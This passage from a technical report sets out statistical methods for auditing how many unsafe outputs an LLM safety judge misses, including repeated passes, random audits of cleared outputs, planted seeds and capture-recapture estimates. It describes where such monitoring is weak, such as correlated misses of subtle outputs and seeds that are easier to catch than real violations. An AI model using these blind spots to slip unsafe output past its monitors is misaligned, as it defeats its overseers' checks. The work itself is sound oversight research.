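Any output missed by every pass is also missed by the best pass, so the share missed by all of them is at most the smallest single-pass miss rate, however the errors are related. Here, that means at most 20 unsafe outputs remain undetected, compared with an expected 4 if the errors were independent. A third batched pass leaves this bound at 20. Adding a pass that judges outputs one at a time and misses 10% lowers it to 10, but that pass alone would give the same bound. A judge that repeats its verdicts exactly reaches the bound, so no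 tighter one is possible without knowing something about how the errors overlap.

For two passes with the same miss rate β, the earlier formula for correlated errors simplifies to β² + ρβ(1 − β). At β = 20%, both passes miss 4% of unsafe outputs when the correlation ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, which is the worst case.

With three passes, pairwise correlations don't determine how many unsafe outputs all three miss. Suppose each pass misses 20 outputs and each pair jointly misses 12. Of the 20 that the first pass misses, the second misses 12 and the third misses 12. Those two groups of 12 must share at least 4 outputs and could share all 12, so all three passes could jointly miss any number from 4 to 12.

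*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that decide which items people will review. An any-flag rule is such a filter, and the share of unsafe outputs it misses can be written as a product that is exact for any number of passes. Each factor is the share that a pass misses among the unsafe outputs that all earlier passes missed. The product given earlier for the Beta example is a special case. Measuring the factors requires a set of known unsafe outputs, and the later factors are estimated from very few of them, since the first two passes miss only about 12 in 100. For an overall bound, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend counting the known unsafe outputs that every pass misses instead of using the product.

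### Auditing the cleared outputs

Labels on flagged outputs are the easiest to get, because someone often reads those outputs anyway, but they can't bound how many unsafe outputs were missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining a second collection with the same flags and the same labels on flagged outputs, in which every cleared output is unsafe. Looking only at flagged outputs can't distinguish the two collections, so a valid bound must allow for the second one. A useful bound therefore requires someone to check cleared outputs too.

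Lawyers have long done this when software sorts documents for disclosure in a lawsuit. They call the share of relevant documents left in the unreviewed set the elusion, and estimate it from a random sample of that set. For a developer, elusion is the share e of cleared outputs that are unsafe. A random sample of n cleared outputs contains no unsafe one with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

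e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: if a sample of n contains no unsafe output, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

If people read 3,000 cleared outputs and find nothing unsafe, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 98 outputs in the cleared set. That is also the prevalence before any judging, so the audit would be compatible with a judge that had removed hardly any of the unsafe outputs. To bound the number remaining at 10, auditors would have to read roughly 29,000 outputs and find none unsafe. An exact calculation, which accounts for auditors not reading the same output twice, reduces this to about 23,400, still nearly a quarter of the cleared set.

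Such an audit also usually fails if a few unsafe outputs remain. A sample of 23,400 would contain at least one unsafe output 96% of the time if 12 remained, and about 74% of the time if 5 remained, even though the developer wants to allow 10.

Choosing the sample more cleverly can't eliminate most of the labelling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the average number of labels needed by any audit that is valid whatever the pattern of misses, including audits that choose each item based on earlier labels. Ruling out 11 or more misses among 98,000 outputs takes at least about 8,000 labels on average, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a set and a 5% risk of failing one with no misses.

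A developer might want to sample more heavily where misses seem likely, such as among outputs the judge passed with low confidence. The guarantee still holds if each group gets its own bound and the permitted 5% error is split between them. But when no misses are found, the split loosens the bound. With two equally large groups and 1,500 clean labels from each, the bound rises from 98 outputs to about 241. Targeted sampling is therefore useful for finding misses but not for showing that few exist. If the suspicious group is small, it is probably better to have people read all of it and audit the rest at random.

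Legal practice also offers a warning about reporting margins of error. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin merely restates the sample size. Two percentage points of the cleared outputs is 1,960 outputs, almost twenty times the number of unsafe outputs in the whole collection.

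Reporting only the estimated number of misses is worse. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that small samples often contain no missed documents, which makes the search look perfect and rewards people for sampling less. If 12 unsafe outputs remain, a sample of 3,000 contains none of them 69% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 96% of the time.

High recall is much easier to guarantee when relevant items are common, as a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari shows. A filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and people label 300 of the rest. If none of the 300 is relevant, the filter has missed at most 853 relevant sentences. It has selected at least 4,983, so its recall is at least 85%. One relevant sentence in the sample would raise the bound on missed sentences to 1,287. In the running example, the judge has found 88 unsafe outputs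 and could have missed 98 even with ten times as many clean labels, so the guaranteed recall is only 47%.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity for checking a model's answers that shows the role of prevalence, p. In this report's notation, the unsafe share of what a judge clears is p(1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged). A ten-point gain in recall lowers that share by about one percentage point when prevalence is 10%, but by only 0.01 points when it is 0.1%. A low rate of unsafe outputs after judging may therefore be due more to low prevalence in the collection than to the judge.

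### Auditors who miss violations

All these bounds assume that the auditor recognises every unsafe output in the sample. Veterinary surveys that aim to show a disease is absent have the same problem because their tests miss some infected animals. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* describes the usual method, which Cameron and Baldock published in 1998. Researchers choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection they want to rule out, and calculate how likely an all-negative sample would be at that level, given the population size and the test's error rates.

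*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* planned 29 samples for a survey of African swine fever on an island with 5,000 animals. The test had a sensitivity of 98%, and the design prevalence was 10%. At that prevalence, each sample would test positive with probability 0.098, so all 29 would be negative about 5% of the time. So few samples were enough because the survey only had to rule out infection in one animal in ten. Ruling out ten unsafe outputs among 98,000, or about one in ten thousand, would take a much larger sample.

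An auditor with sensitivity s detects unsafe outputs at a rate of s × e, so the bound on e becomes 3/(ns). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive the same correction, taking s as the minimum sensitivity for any unsafe item. The table gives the largest number of unsafe outputs compatible with the auditor finding none in the sample. It leaves out the slight tightening of the bound from sampling without replacement.

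| Clean sample | Auditor finds all | Finds 90% | Finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 974 | 1,082 | 1,947 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 109 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 33 | 59 |
| 29,400 | 10 | 11 | 20 |

The bound depends on the auditor's sensitivity on unsafe outputs that the judge missed. These tend to be subtle, so an auditor who catches 90% of ordinary violations may catch far fewer of them.

Using another LLM as the auditor makes this worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 items that a model called Decider Choice had confidently gotten wrong, in tasks such as grading essays and dialogues. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. If an auditor corrected only the remaining 13% of errors, the bound from a clean sample of 3,000 would rise to about 725 outputs. Grading essays is not safety judging, and some of the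 "errors" may be faults in the labels, but an LLM auditor's average accuracy clearly doesn't show how many of another model's misses it would catch.

Auditors also raise false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* allows for these by accepting some positive results. Up to 7 positives among 500 pigs still support the conclusion, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% are infected. If the surveyors underestimate the test's specificity, they accept too many positives and may declare an infected region clean. An LLM auditor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 30 safe outputs in a sample of 3,000, so people need to check each flagged output.

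### Planting known unsafe outputs

The developer can add known unsafe outputs to the collection and count how many the judge finds, instead of searching for real misses. If the two passes together find all 299 added outputs, the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. With 88 real unsafe outputs found, a 1% miss rate would imply about one left undetected. The audit needed more than 23,000 labels for a weaker result.

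The difference arises because seeding assumes that seeds are as hard to detect as the real unsafe outputs, while the audit doesn't need that assumption. In 1972, Mills proposed seeding software with artificial defects before testing. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), later attempts ran into problems with the assumption of equal difficulty, and Musa argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

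The judge in the earlier case misses each of 90 easy unsafe outputs 2% of the time and each of 10 hard ones 82% of the time. With two independent passes, it misses an easy output 0.04% of the time, so a developer who used 299 easy seeds would find them all in 89% of trials. The developer would then conclude that the miss rate is below 1%, while about 7 of the 10 hard outputs remained undetected.

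Seeds taken from outputs the judge flagged earlier necessarily have this fault. To get a representative set, people would have to label randomly chosen outputs and keep the unsafe ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, getting 299 seeds would require about 299,000 labels, three times the size of the collection.

The detection rate can also vary greatly by type of seed. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from publications and had a model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages, but none of 40 wrong entries created by swapping columns or rows. An overall rate would mostly reflect how many errors of each type the researchers planted. A developer should therefore report a separate miss rate for each kind of violation and include kinds that the judge is likely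 to miss.

Rewording a few originals many times doesn't produce many independent seeds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants errors in research manuscripts, such as reversed trends and exaggerated claims, and treats repeated tests of the same error as one cluster in its analysis. Similarly, 299 seeds made from 30 unsafe outputs form 30 clusters, because a judge that fails to recognise one original may well miss all ten versions of it.

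Seeding changes the composition of a batch, which can change verdicts. The developer can limit this effect by replacing one safe output in a batch of 32 with one seed at a random position. Most real unsafe outputs are also the only unsafe output in their batch, so the seed is judged under typical conditions. The seed may also affect the verdicts on the real outputs around it, so the developer needs to judge those outputs again without it. With 299 seeds in 3,125 batches, this second judging adds about 10% to the number of calls in a pass.

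The prompt shouldn't reveal that there are seeds, or how many. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) told models how many errors a text contained. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for finding them rose from 0.28 to 0.51. In a seeding test, the first effect rewards a judge for flagging the expected number of outputs regardless of which ones, and the second overstates how well the judge works without the hint.

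### Estimating misses from the overlap

Capture-recapture needs no planted outputs. Biologists catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m carry a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, the population is about

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Briand and colleagues trace the corresponding method for software to Basin, who in 1973 used the defects found by a first tester in place of planted ones. Two passes of a judge can serve as the two testers once people have removed the false alarms.

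In the Beta example, each pass finds 80 unsafe outputs and both find 72. The formula gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 / 72 = 88.9. The two passes find 88 together, so only 0.9 seem to be missing, but the true number is 12.

The formula assumes that the second pass finds the same share of all unsafe outputs as of those that the first pass found. But the first pass mostly finds easy ones, and the second finds 72 of those 80, or 90%, compared with 80% overall. The stronger this effect is, the more complete the search appears:

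| Correlation between misses | Found by at least one pass | Estimated missing | Truly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.07 | 94.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.68 | 85.1 | 0.3 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In the study by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 screened the same literature twice. The two runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 eligible records, with 247 in common, so together they found 276. The formula estimates a total of 276.9. A reviewer relying on it would conclude that about one record was missing, but at least 40 were.

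The same bias appears in other fields. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, models that allowed some defects to be harder to find had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that disease registers produce too low a count when their sources tend to record the same patients. It recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between two sources can't be detected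 from those two alone.

A third pass with the same judge doesn't solve the problem. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses an estimator by Chao that allows for unequal chances of detection and gives a lower bound on the total. After three passes in the Beta example, the estimator gives about 2 undetected unsafe outputs, while the true value is 8.8. The lower bound is valid, but someone deciding whether to release the outputs needs an upper bound.

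The data can't show which assumption about the undetected outputs is right. Two passes produce three counts: 72 unsafe outputs found by both, 8 only by the first and 8 only by the second. A model that assumes the passes are independent fits these counts perfectly and estimates that both passes missed 0.9 unsafe outputs. The Beta model also fits them perfectly, but estimates 12. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models with identical fits can give arbitrarily different totals, and advise against producing any estimate if no assumption can be justified. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes counting only individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. For a judge, that would leave out the unsafe outputs it nearly always misses.

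### Combining the methods

Capture-recapture becomes sound if one of the two passes is a random sample that people label, because whether an output enters the sample then doesn't depend on how easily the judge detects it. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) call this sample an anchor stream in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They apply the method to breast cancer recurrence, supplementing hospital reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. The simplest efficient estimate, which *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) also gives, divides the number of cases found only by the sample by the sampling fraction, then adds the number of cases in the existing reports.

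Applied to the judge, the anchor stream design means confirming the 88 unsafe outputs among about 2,100 flagged ones and auditing a random sample of cleared outputs. A sample of 3,000 covers 3.1% of the cleared set, so each unsafe output found in the sample adds about 33 to the estimated total. The estimate averages 100, which is the true total, but any single audit usually gives 88 or 121. The anchor stream removes the bias of capture-recapture, but for rare violations it needs as large a sample as the elusion audit because it is essentially the same audit.

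Seeding and auditing complement each other. Suppose 36 of 299 varied seeds get past both passes. The miss rate is then below about 16% with 95% confidence, which would leave roughly 17 unsafe outputs at most, given the 88 found. An audit of 3,000 cleared outputs that finds no violations supports a limit of 98 undetected unsafe outputs. The developer can report both limits. The first holds if the real violations are no harder to detect than the seeds, and the second holds however hard they are to detect, provided the auditors recognise them. If the developer wants 95% confidence that both limits hold, each can have only a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the second from 98 to about 120.

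The overlap between passes is still useful as a warning. If people confirm many unsafe outputs that only one pass flagged, more probably remain and another pass may be worthwhile. If they confirm few, the judge may have found nearly all the unsafe outputs, or it may be missing the same ones on every pass.

The developer has to finalize the judge, the prompt and the rule for ending the audit before seeing any audit labels. If the developer chooses the number of passes afterwards, each option normally has to meet a stricter standard. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to avoid this when the permitted number of misses is set in advance. The developer tests the procedure with the most passes first, removes one pass at a time, and keeps the shortest version that met the limit before the first failure. If the audit uncovers a missed violation and the developer rewrites the judging rule to catch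 it, the labels become design data, and the developer needs a fresh sample to certify the new judge.
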